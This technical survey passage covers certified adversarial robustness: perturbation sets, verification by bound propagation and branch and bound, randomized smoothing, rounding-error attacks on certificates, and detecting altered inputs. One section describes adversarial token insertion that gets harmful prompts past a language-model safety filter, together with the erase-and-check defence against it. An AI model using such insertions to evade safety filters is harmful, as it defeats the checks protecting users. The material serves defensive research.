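Laidlaw and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks within these sets and tested it against four other kinds of attack: l-infinity, l2, small spatial distortions and recolouring. It classified 27.8% of images correctly under all four, compared with 1.0% for a network trained only on l-infinity attacks. However, the l-infinity-trained network was more accurate on unaltered images (86.8% compared with 71.6%) and under l-infinity attacks at 8/255 (49.0% compared with 28.7%).

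### When the distance itself can be attacked

Neural networks that measure similarity are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, just as classifiers are. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated attacks on leading perceptual metrics, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) lists LPIPS and DreamSim among those that aren't robust. The perturbation set may therefore wrongly exclude an invisible change because it moves φ(x) a long way, or wrongly include a visible change because it barely moves φ(x), even if that change alters the true class.

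The first error appears in the results of Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, who gave the first proofs of robustness over LPIPS balls. Their classifier stores several prototypes for each class, which are points in the space of φ, and assigns an image the class of the nearest one. Suppose the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance a and the nearest of any other class is at distance b. Moving the image by r increases a by at most r and reduces b by at most r, so the prediction can't change while

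r < (b − a)/2.

With a = 0.6 and b = 1.8, for example, the certified radius is 0.6. Voráček and Hein also derive larger radii from known limits on φ, such as its values never being negative. The certificate still covers some points in the space of φ that no image produces, so the certified radius can be smaller than necessary.

On CIFAR-10, their classifier had 80.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 40.5% certified accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues' network had 9.8% accuracy when attacked under the same distance. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites these figures in its account of certified prototype classifiers.

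However, the accuracy of Voráček and Hein's classifier fell to 2% under l-infinity attacks at 4/255 and to 0% at 8/255. The certificates are still valid, so for the certified images, the pixel changes that fooled the classifier must lie outside the certified LPIPS ball. These changes are small in l-infinity norm but large in LPIPS distance, which is computed from AlexNet's features. A proof of robustness over an LPIPS ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness over a small norm ball.

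LipSim keeps the perceptual set from excluding small changes by using a network φ whose signals change no more than the pixels do, so that ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖x' − x‖₂. The perceptual set of radius ε then contains the whole l2 ball of radius ε. The set can still include images very different from x, because their signals can be similar to those of x.

Perceptual sets also make attacks harder to compute. They are generally not convex, so a straight line between two points in the set may leave it, and programs can only approximate the point in the set nearest to a point outside it.

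### Sets learned from pairs of images

Some changes, such as new lighting, are easy to photograph but hard to describe with a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a network called a generator on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an altered version. The generator G takes an original x and a short list of numbers z that specifies the alteration. The perturbation set is

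U(x) = {G(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε}.

The permitted z form a ball, which the generator maps to a different set of images for each x. Another network adjusts the ball's centre and scale based on x.

Wong and Kolter want the set to contain a close match for every real altered image, and they want real alterations to be likely when z is drawn at random. They prove that their training method meets both conditions if its objective reaches a good enough value. Neither condition requires every image in the set to keep its true class. A set of all possible images would meet the first condition perfectly, so someone still has to look at what the generator produces.

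Tests of the method used CIFAR-10 with 12 severe corruptions, including blur and fog. The radii 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the z values for real corruptions, so even the largest radius excludes about a quarter of these corruptions.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked, ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
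| On corrupted images | 90.6% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Against l-infinity attacks | 89.7% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Against attacks in the learned set | 94.6% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last network had an advantage because it was tested on the same perturbation set it was trained on. But it also did better on three kinds of corruption absent from training, scoring 89.9% compared with 85.0% for the network trained directly on corrupted images.

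In another experiment, Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, to train networks that label the material at each point of an image. Training against attacks in the learned set, instead of on the photographs directly, raised accuracy under attack at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%. The method needs matching pictures of the same scene, which few applications have.

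Robustness is easier to prove over learned sets than over perceptual ones because the ball of z values is simple. Wong and Kolter apply randomized smoothing to z, which gives a certified radius in z, not in pixels. Another approach joins the generator and classifier into one network with input z. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses an exact verification program to check whether this network gives the correct class for every permitted z. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes test problems of this kind, in which a generator slants handwritten digits.

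Such a proof covers every alteration the generator can produce within the ball, but not real alterations it fails to reproduce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists this mismatch as a limitation, along with the fact that verification programs can handle only small networks. It recommends that people check both the generated alterations and any counterexamples the program finds.

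## Testing and proving that the prediction stays the same

Once an analyst has fixed U(x), a program can search the set for a point that the classifier puts in another class, or try to prove that no such point exists. Finding one disproves robustness. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because another technique might find a point that the first one missed, as Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) note in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*.

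### Searching the set for a change of class

A very small network is enough to show both approaches. It has two inputs, a and b, and two ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a − b), s = h₁ − h₂ − 1.

The network predicts class A when the score s is positive and class B otherwise. At x = (1, 1), the units output 2 and 0, so s = 1 and the class is A. Suppose U(x) is the l-infinity ball of radius 0.6 around x, so each coordinate can be anything from 0.4 to 1.6.

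Projected gradient descent can start at x or at a random point of U(x). Here it moves both inputs by a fixed step in the direction that lowers s, and projects the result back onto U(x) if it falls outside. It repeats this until the class changes or it reaches the step limit.

With a step of 0.35, the search moves from (1, 1) to (0.65, 0.65) and then to (0.3, 0.3), which is outside the set. (Software sets the slope of a ReLU unit at 0 to 0, so h₂ doesn't affect the direction here.) Projection moves the point back to (0.4, 0.4), where s = −0.2 and the class is B. The network is therefore not robust at radius 0.6.

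At radius 0.4, the same search ends at (0.6, 0.6), where s = 0.2 and the class is still A. Without projection, it would have continued to (0.3, 0.3) and found class B. But that point is 0.7 away from x, so it doesn't refute a claim of robustness at radius 0.4.

The search can also miss a change of class inside the set. Suppose a classifier has one input t and the score 1 + 0.5t − 5 × ReLU(t − 0.5), and U(0) is the interval from −1 to 1. From t = 0, the score decreases to the left, so the search moves to t = −1 and gets stuck there with a score of 0.5. The class is different at t = 1, where the score is −1. A search finds this point if it starts to the right of 0.5, which a random start has a 25% chance of doing. Ten random starts all miss it about 6% of the time. For an image network, nobody knows how large the useful starting region is, so this percentage can't be calculated.

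### Bounding the output over the whole set

A proof has to cover every point of U(x) at once. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each input with the range of values it can take and computing a range for every unit, layer by layer. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. *Towards Certifying the Asymmetric Robustness for Neural Networks* (Li, Ji and colleagues) gives the rule for the two most common types of layer. A ReLU unit is easier, since its output range runs from the ReLU of the low end to the ReLU of the high end.

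At radius 0.2, both inputs of the small network are between 0.8 and 1.2, so a + b is between 1.6 and 2.4, and so is h₁. The difference a − b is between −0.4 and 0.4, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.4. The lowest score these ranges allow is 1.6 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, which is positive, so the network is robust at this radius.

| Radius | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Computed range of s | True lowest s | Result |
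|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.6 | proved |
| 0.4 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.8 | 0.2 | unknown |
| 0.6 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0 to 1.2 | −1.4 to 2.2 | −0.2 | unknown |

The computed ranges are too wide because they combine values that can't occur together. At radius 0.4, h₁ is 1.2 only at (0.6, 0.6), while h₂ is 0.8 only at (1.4, 0.6). The method still subtracts one from the other, so it returns "unknown" both at radius 0.4, where the network is robust, and at 0.6, where it isn't. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the ranges keep widening. Tighter methods replace the ranges with linear functions of the inputs, which preserve some information about how the values depend on each other.

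### Splitting the problem into cases

Exact methods remove the slack by treating the two states of a ReLU unit separately. At radius 0.4, a + b is always positive, so only the second unit needs splitting:

- If a ≥ b, then h₂ = a − b and s = (a + b) − (a − b) − 1 = 2b − 1. Since b is at least 0.6, s is at least 0.2.
- If a < b, then h₂ = 0 and s = a + b − 1, which is also at least 0.2.

The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at radius 0.4.

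Programs automate this with branch and bound, which De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) describe in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. The program looks for a counterexample and computes a lower bound on the lead of the predicted class. If the bound is positive, that case is finished. If not, the program splits the case by fixing the sign of one unit's input and repeats the process on both halves. Once it has fixed all the signs, the network is linear and nothing is left to approximate, so in principle the program always reaches an answer.

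In practice, a verifier that splits the problem into cases may run out of time, because each split can double the number of cases. Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, cite a proof that computing the exact l-infinity radius is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Verification programs therefore have a time limit and return one of three answers: proved, refuted or inconclusive.

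GeoCert, a program by Jordan and colleagues, computes the exact robustness radius of a ReLU network at an input x. Such a network divides the input space into pieces with flat sides and is linear within each piece. GeoCert starts in the piece that contains x and repeatedly crosses the side nearest to x that it hasn't yet crossed. When the nearest remaining side is part of the decision boundary, its distance from x is the robustness radius. If the program stops earlier, the distance reached so far is still a proven lower bound on the radius, and this bound grows the longer the program runs.

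De Palma and colleagues instead use the verifier to find which inputs can vary together without changing the class. In one example, a small network trained on breast-cancer records has nine inputs, each of which may change by up to 0.6. The verifier proves that the class stays the same when inputs 1 to 5 all vary. It finds a counterexample when input 6 also varies, and it times out when input 7 is tried in its place. With 6 and 7 fixed, it can add input 8 but times out on input 9. The certificate set therefore allows changes in six of the nine inputs. The timeouts leave open whether input 7 or 9 could also vary without changing the class.

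They also applied their method to an MNIST network with roughly 230,000 ReLU units. Proofs of global robustness have so far covered only networks with a few hundred.

### Networks trained to be provable

How often a proof succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) used adversarially trained networks as teachers. On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, one teacher classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verification program α,β-CROWN failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images. The same happened with the teachers for the other datasets and radii.

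They then trained a "student" network of the same design with two goals. On attacked images, the student had to match the teacher's class probabilities on the unaltered originals. It also had to keep the ranges from interval bound propagation narrow enough to prove robustness. These are the students' results:

| Images | Radius | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
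|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The last two columns give upper and lower bounds on each student's robust accuracy, which differ by at most about three points. The first column shows the accuracy on unaltered images that is lost in exchange for robustness. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 student is almost 20 points less accurate on these images than its teacher.

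These certified accuracies are the highest so far for ReLU networks on these tests. At 8/255, SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39%. The RobustBench record at the same radius is 75.28%, but that is accuracy under attack, and nobody has proved that network robust. Some of the 35-point gap is a real difference between the networks, and some may be robustness that current programs can't prove. The high figure for MNIST at 0.3 should also be read with care, because in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, a program altered images at that radius so that people saw a different digit in 21% of them.

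As Melis and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the interval term on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy rose at first, then collapsed. Surprisingly, training with crude interval bounds works better than training with tighter ones. One explanation they cite is that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and harder to optimise.

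### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The smoothed classifier g takes a vote among the answers that the original classifier f gives to many copies of x, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every input number. If p is the winner's share of the votes, g gives the same answer everywhere within the l2 radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

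where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5:

| Vote share p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |

The size of the certificate set varies from input to input because the vote share does, even though the noise is the same for every input.

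The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose f answers A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other, and A gets 90% of the votes at x. The boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from x, a distance of 0.64. If x moves that distance straight towards the boundary, the noise is centred on the boundary and A's share drops to 50%. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no classifier with the same vote share at x can lose its majority if x moves a shorter distance. The proof holds for any f, including networks of any size or design.

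The formula assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival. If the rival's share is known to be at most q, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For p = 0.6 and q = 0.2 this gives 0.27 instead of 0.13.

The guarantee covers the vote, not a single answer from f. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) reports experiments in which accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 85.1% with σ = 0.12, 79.2% with σ = 0.25 and 67.4% with σ = 0.50.

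The l2 ball is also poorly suited to proving l-infinity robustness. The corners of the 8/255 cube around a CIFAR-10 image are at an l2 distance of 1.74 from the image, so with σ = 0.5 the top class needs about 99.975% of the vote for the certified ball to contain the cube. Other kinds of noise give guarantees in other norms. Lee and colleagues prove that uniform noise between −γ and γ gives an l1 radius of γ(2p − 1), which is 0.8 for γ = 1 and a vote share of p = 0.9. The l-infinity radius for the same noise is about 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, because it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

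### Estimating the vote share

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program uses a lower confidence bound on p, estimated from a sample of votes. If 900 of 1,000 votes go to one class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the certified radius for σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to about 0.56. The certificate then has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. If the bound isn't above 0.5, the program abstains.

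Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even when all n votes agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n):

| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p | Largest radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of votes from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 50%. Certified accuracy drops to zero at the ceiling, however robust g is. Súkeník and colleagues call this drop a "waterfall".

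The votes take time to collect. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) reports that certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor.

### Certificate sets that are not balls

A ball around x in which the prediction stays the same can't extend past the nearest change of class, even if the prediction stays the same much further out in every other direction. For example, a classifier might take one input between 0 and 1 and change its prediction at 0.5. At x = 0.3, the largest symmetric interval with the same prediction is 0.1 to 0.5, although the prediction is the same from 0 to 0.5.

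Eiras and colleagues certify ellipsoids by giving each input number i its own noise level σᵢ. The vote is then constant for every change δ that satisfies

√(δ₁²/σ₁² + … + δₙ²/σₙ²) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p),

again assuming a single rival. With two inputs, noise levels of 0.5 and 1, and p = 0.9, the ellipse extends 0.64 in one direction and 1.28 in the other. Their program fits the noise levels to each image so as to make the ellipsoid as large as possible, and requires it to contain the best ball it has found for that image. For one CIFAR-10 network, the share of images with a correct answer and a certified l2 radius of at least 0.5 was 51% with the same noise for all images, 62% with one noise level fitted per image, and 77% with ellipsoids.

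They compare ellipsoids by volume, but convert the volume back into a kind of average radius. This is sensible because volumes are misleading in 3,072 dimensions, where a ball with a 1% larger radius has about 19 trillion times the volume. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reports volumes many orders of magnitude above those of earlier methods, and the same caution applies. Its classifier keeps only the directions in which the training images vary most and adds the noise to what remains. The certificate set is a cylinder with a limited radius in the directions the classifier keeps and no limit in the ones it discards, since a change there never reaches the network.

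*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) obtains flat-sided sets of inputs on which the prediction stays the same, without using noise. Its classifier stores training images s₁, s₂ and so on. It multiplies the input by a constant λ and finds the nearest point d for which every product sᵢ · d is between −1 and 1. The stored images whose product is exactly −1 or 1 are "active", and the classifier can, for example, choose the most common class among them. The permitted points d form a solid with flat faces. If the points found for two inputs lie on the same face, the same images are active, so the predicted class is the same.

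For example, suppose the classifier stores (1, 0) from class A and (0, 1) from class B, and λ = 2. The permitted points form a square from −1 to 1 in both directions. The input (0.8, 0.3) becomes (1.6, 0.6), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0.6), on the right-hand side. Only the first stored point is active, so the class is A. The same is true of every input whose first number is at least 0.5 and whose second is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. The input (0.8, 0.3) is 0.2 below the top edge of this region, so no ball around it with a radius above 0.2 fits inside. But the region also contains (0.55, −0.45), which is 0.79 from the input.

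Pal and colleagues compared this classifier with a smoothed network on MNIST, after scaling every image to an l2 length of 1. The smoothed network's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a radius of about 0.06. They then attacked that network using only changes inside their own certificate sets. Each step of the attack needed a second projection, from the ball onto the flat-sided set, which required solving an optimisation problem. Under these attacks, the smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.4, while their classifier still recognised many of the digits.

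This proves that the flat-sided sets cover some changes that defeat the smoothed network. It doesn't prove that Pal and colleagues' classifier is more robust overall, because the attacks stayed inside that classifier's own certificate set, where its answer can't change. The smoothed network's ball can also include changes outside the flat-sided set. Pal and colleagues' design suits data in which each class lies close to a flat, low-dimensional surface, and they acknowledge that real datasets may not be like this.

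### Noise levels that depend on the input

A fixed σ is a compromise between inputs near a decision boundary, which need little noise, and inputs far from it, which could have much larger radii with more noise. The proof of the radius formula fails if σ(x) is chosen separately for each input, because it compares the votes at x and x' under the same noise, whereas the classifier would use σ(x') at x'. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of this problem in existing methods.

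For example, suppose f returns A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. At 0, with σ = 0.5, A gets 95.4% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.845. If the rule for choosing σ assigns 2 to the input 0.1, A gets only 38% of the votes there. The smoothed prediction then changes to B at a distance of 0.1, well inside the supposedly certified radius.

Súkeník and colleagues worked out what a correct proof would need. When the two noise levels differ, the worst-case classifier has a spherical boundary instead of a flat one, because it separates the two kinds of noise by their size. This separation is easy in many dimensions. For an input of 3,072 numbers, the l2 length of the noise is almost always within about 1 of 27.7 when σ = 0.5, and within about 1 of 26.3 when σ is 5% lower.

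The noise levels at x and x' must therefore be very similar. The table gives the lowest ratio σ(x')/σ(x) at which a proof is possible. Below that ratio, no x' can be certified, however close it is to x.

| Images | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

They fix this by requiring that log σ change by at most r per unit of l2 distance. At a distance R from x, the noise level is then between σ(x)e^(−rR) and σ(x)e^(rR), and they prove that checking these two extremes is enough. The certified radius is the largest R that passes both checks.

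In their experiments, r was 0.01 or 0.02, so σ could change by only about 1% or 2% over a distance of 1. They used more noise for images far from their nearest training images. Compared with fixed noise, this improved certified accuracy when σ was around 0.12 or 0.25 and generally reduced it at higher noise levels. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't change significantly. Numerical problems kept the method from working on ImageNet. The proof is sound, but it lets σ vary so little that Súkeník and colleagues see limited potential in the approach.

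Another solution is to keep σ constant in a region around each input. Eiras and colleagues do this with a memory of certified regions. The program checks each new region against the memory, and in their reported results it abstains if two regions overlap. The answer for an input can then depend on which inputs came before it, and the memory keeps growing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) avoids the memory by certifying the choice of σ as well as the class. It proves that the ordinary certificate is valid wherever σ is constant. If the class has a radius of 0.8 under fixed noise and the choice of σ has a radius of 0.5, the answer is constant within a radius of 0.5. Each certificate has a small chance of error, and in the worst case these chances add up.

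*AdaptDel* (2025) extends the idea to sequences of varying length, such as text. Its noise is random deletion at a rate that depends on the input, and its certificate remains sound.

### Rounding errors in the proof itself

The attack that Jin and colleagues used to exploit rounding errors in linear classifiers also works on neural networks. They started from an MNIST image and changed it in steps of 0.00001 until the network's prediction changed. They then ran a verification program to check robustness at exactly that distance. A correct program cannot certify robustness there, because a counterexample is already known.

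| Verification method | Network | Counterexamples tested | Wrongly "proved" robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | One hidden unit | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Mixed-integer programming | 100 hidden units | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |

In experiments, randomized smoothing certificates were violated for up to 21% of images, although they allowed for an error rate of only 0.1%. The 0.1% accounts for the chance of drawing unlucky random samples, but not for rounding errors.

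These tests measured the size of the change to the input in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can slightly underestimate it. For linear classifiers trained on MNIST, Jin and colleagues also used a guaranteed upper limit on the size. With that limit, the highest attack success rate for any classifier fell from 23% to 0.16%, so most of the violations for these classifiers depended on how the change was measured. They didn't repeat the stricter test on neural networks, where the true rates may also be much lower.

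The errors are often tiny. In one MNIST example, the computed radius was wrong in the 13th decimal place, which matters only if U(x) reaches almost to the edge of the certificate set. But the error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In a linear model designed to make the error large, the radius was off by about 1,000. Once Jin and colleagues switched to interval arithmetic, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

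## Using a certificate when the input may already be altered

Researchers usually test robustness around clean inputs from a dataset, but a deployed system receives an input z that may be a clean input x or something an attacker made from x. The system can only compute a proof for the region around z, and that proof is useful only if the region contains x.

### The set of possible originals

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, define the inverse set of a received input z as

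U⁻¹(z) = {x in X : z in U(x)}.

It contains every input that a permitted change could have turned into z. If the attacker made only permitted changes, the original is somewhere in this set. A proof that covers the whole set therefore covers the original too:

if U⁻¹(z) ⊆ C(z), then f(x) = f(z).

For a norm ball with the same radius at every input, U⁻¹(z) is U(z), because the distance from x to z equals the distance from z to x. A received image therefore needs the same check as a clean one.

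Many other sets lack this symmetry. Suppose a letter scale can read up to 5 g too high but never too low, and the sorting machine's cut-off is 100 g. For a reading of 103 g, U(z) runs from 103 to 108 g. The machine labels every weight in that range "heavy", so a check of U(z) succeeds. But the letter's true weight is between 98 and 103 g, and the machine would label 98 g "standard".

If an attacker may insert up to two words into a text, the original is the received text with up to two words removed. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes the same reversal for inputs made of 0s and 1s. If the attacker may turn up to three 0s into 1s and one 1 into a 0, recovering the original can take up to three changes from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1. A limit on the total number of insertions, deletions and substitutions is symmetric,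 because each edit can be undone by one edit.

| Permitted change | Received input z | U(z) | Possible originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale error of up to 5 g either way | 103 g | 98 to 108 g | 98 to 108 g |
| Reading up to 5 g too high | 103 g | 103 to 108 g | 98 to 103 g |
| Brightness changed by up to 10% of its value | 180 | 162 to 198 | about 164 to 200 |
| Up to two words inserted | A seven-word message | Messages of seven to nine words | Messages of five to seven words |

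Synonym lists can also be asymmetric. If each word's list contains its eight nearest neighbours, the list for "flick" may include "film" even though the list for "film" doesn't include "flick". A system that receives "film" has to treat every word whose list contains "film" as a possible original.

### Erasing what an attacker may have inserted

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) applies this idea to harmful requests sent to a language model. An attacker adds tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful prompt so that a safety filter no longer labels it harmful. The defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the received prompt and on versions of it with some tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful. If the attacker added no more tokens than the defence can erase, one of these versions is the original prompt, so the defence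 blocks the altered prompt whenever the filter labels the original harmful.

The number of erased versions to check depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For one continuous block of up to 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt, there are at most about 2,000 versions. If the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, erasing up to three already gives 166,750. The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, so the defence may block a harmless one if erasing some of its words leaves something that looks harmful.

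### Perturbation sets whose radius varies

When the radius of a norm ball depends on the input, one input can lie in another's ball without the reverse being true. Suppose inputs are numbers, and the radius is 2 for inputs up to 1 and 1 for larger inputs. An attacker who starts from a clean input at 0 can move it anywhere from −2 to 2, and chooses 1.5. The ball around the received input has radius 1, so it runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and does not contain the original input.

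Suppose the classifier predicts B up to 0.4 and A above that. It then predicts A throughout the ball around 1.5, so the check succeeds even though the attack changed the prediction from B to A. The possible originals of 1.5 range from −0.5 to 2.5, so checking that range would have detected the change of class at 0.4.

The same thing can happen when the radius is half the distance to the nearest example of another class. In the letter example, this rule gives the 60 g letter a radius of 21 g, so the letter may read as 81 g. At 81 g, the rule gives a radius of only 10.5 g, which doesn't reach back to 60 g.

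A larger check can fix this if the radius changes slowly. Suppose the radius r changes by at most L per unit of distance, with L below 1. For any possible original x of z,

d(x, z) ≤ r(x) ≤ r(z) + L × d(x, z), so d(x, z) ≤ r(z) / (1 − L).

With the half-distance rule, L is 1/2, so the radius at 81 g doubles to 21 g. The check then runs from 60 to 102 g and includes the heavy letter at 102 g, so no machine that labels that letter correctly can pass. If the rule uses a third of the distance instead, the formula gives a radius of 10.5 g, and a machine can pass that check. The exact inverse set can also be smaller than the range this bound gives. Under the half-distance rule, the possible standard originals of 81 g run only from 60 to 88 g.

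Certified radii can vary between inputs without causing this problem. If the attacker's limit is ε at every input, the system only has to check that the certified radius at z is at least ε, whatever radius it would have certified at x.

Smoothing with input-dependent noise needs one more check, because the noise level at the original input might differ from the level at z. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* proves it is enough that both the certified radius at z and the radius around z within which the noise level is constant exceed ε.

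### What the proof establishes about the original

If an attacker can change an image by at most ε, a sound certificate of radius ε around the received image z proves that the attack didn't change the prediction. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) proposed using certificates this way to detect attacks. The system flags any input it can't certify. It therefore flags every change of at most ε that altered the prediction, but it also flags some clean inputs.

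If a system used the CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained for a radius of 8/255 and withheld all uncertified answers, these false alarms would make it lose a third of its correct answers even when nobody attacked it.

A certificate on z doesn't prove that the prediction is right. In the ImageNet tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, randomized smoothing certified 70.06% of images at an l2 radius of 0.14, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one in five certified predictions was wrong.

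A successful check also does not prove that z is clean. If an 80 g letter reads as 84 g and the cut-off is 100 g, a check with a radius of 5 g succeeds. The reading is wrong, but the error is harmless because the machine gives the same answer for both weights.

The proof also can't show that the attacker kept to the permitted changes. If someone makes the 98 g letter read as 123 g, the machine classifies it as heavy, and that prediction stays the same for any further change of less than 23 g. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this with images. Its attack made changes that were large in the norm but hard for a viewer to notice, and the certified classifiers misclassified the altered images with a large certified radius.

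### Smaller certificates and attack detectors

A certificate with half the attacker's radius is sometimes enough. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers a system that refuses to answer when the prediction isn't constant within ε/2 of the received input z. If the system answers, and the prediction is also constant within ε/2 of the original input x, then x and z must have the same predicted class whenever they are at most ε apart, because their midpoint is within ε/2 of both.

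For example, suppose the machine's cut-off is 110 g, readings can be off by up to 10 g, and the machine answers only when its prediction is constant within 5 g of the reading. A 104 g letter, whose own prediction is constant within 5 g, can read as anything from 94 to 114 g. The machine answers "standard" for readings up to about 105 g and gives no answer for the rest, so it never calls this letter "heavy". The prediction for a 107 g letter isn't constant within 5 g, and the machine answers "heavy" if the letter reads as 116 g. The machine has only the reading, so it can't determine whether the letter's true weight met the condition. Requiring a constant prediction within the full 10 g prevents this error, because the machine then answers "heavy" only for readings from about 120 g, which is 13 g above the letter's weight.

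Detecting whether someone has altered z may be no easier than classifying it correctly despite the change. Tramèr proves that a detector that works against changes of up to ε could be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. When the detector rejects z, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of z for an input that the detector accepts, and copies its class. The original is one such input, and any other is within ε of the original, where the detector accepts only correctly classified inputs.

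This search is far too slow for practical use, but it gives a way to judge claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best result without extra training data was about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Simple programs can spot the standard RobustBench attacks, but those attacks don't try to avoid detection.

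### Whether certified robustness implies security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, and that significant challenges remain before anyone can deploy it meaningfully. They identify three gaps:

- a "paradox of detection without distinction";
- a lack of clear criteria by which practitioners can evaluate certification schemes;
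- security risks that arise from what users expect when they hear that robustness is "guaranteed".

A program can detect whether another class lies near an input, but this doesn't show whether the input is clean or already altered. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), which studies attacks on certified models, makes the same point about certificates. It calls an attack "confident" if the altered input has a certified radius above zero.

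Some attacks produce an altered input that is certified for the wrong class, which doesn't contradict the guarantee. Suppose the cut-off is 100 g and a 98 g letter reads as 103 g. The machine answers "heavy", and that answer is provably constant within almost 3 g of the reading. But the original is 5 g away, so a system that requires a radius of 5 g gives no answer. Whenever an alteration changes the class, a sound certificate around the altered input can't reach the original, so its radius must be smaller than the alteration. A positive radius therefore gives no protection until the operator compares it with the largest change an attacker can make.

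Defenders of certification can answer that it doesn't matter whether an input has already been altered, as long as the alteration is within the permitted set. In that case, an altered input passes Wong and Kolter's check only if the alteration left the prediction unchanged. This resolves the paradox only for attackers who stay inside the set.

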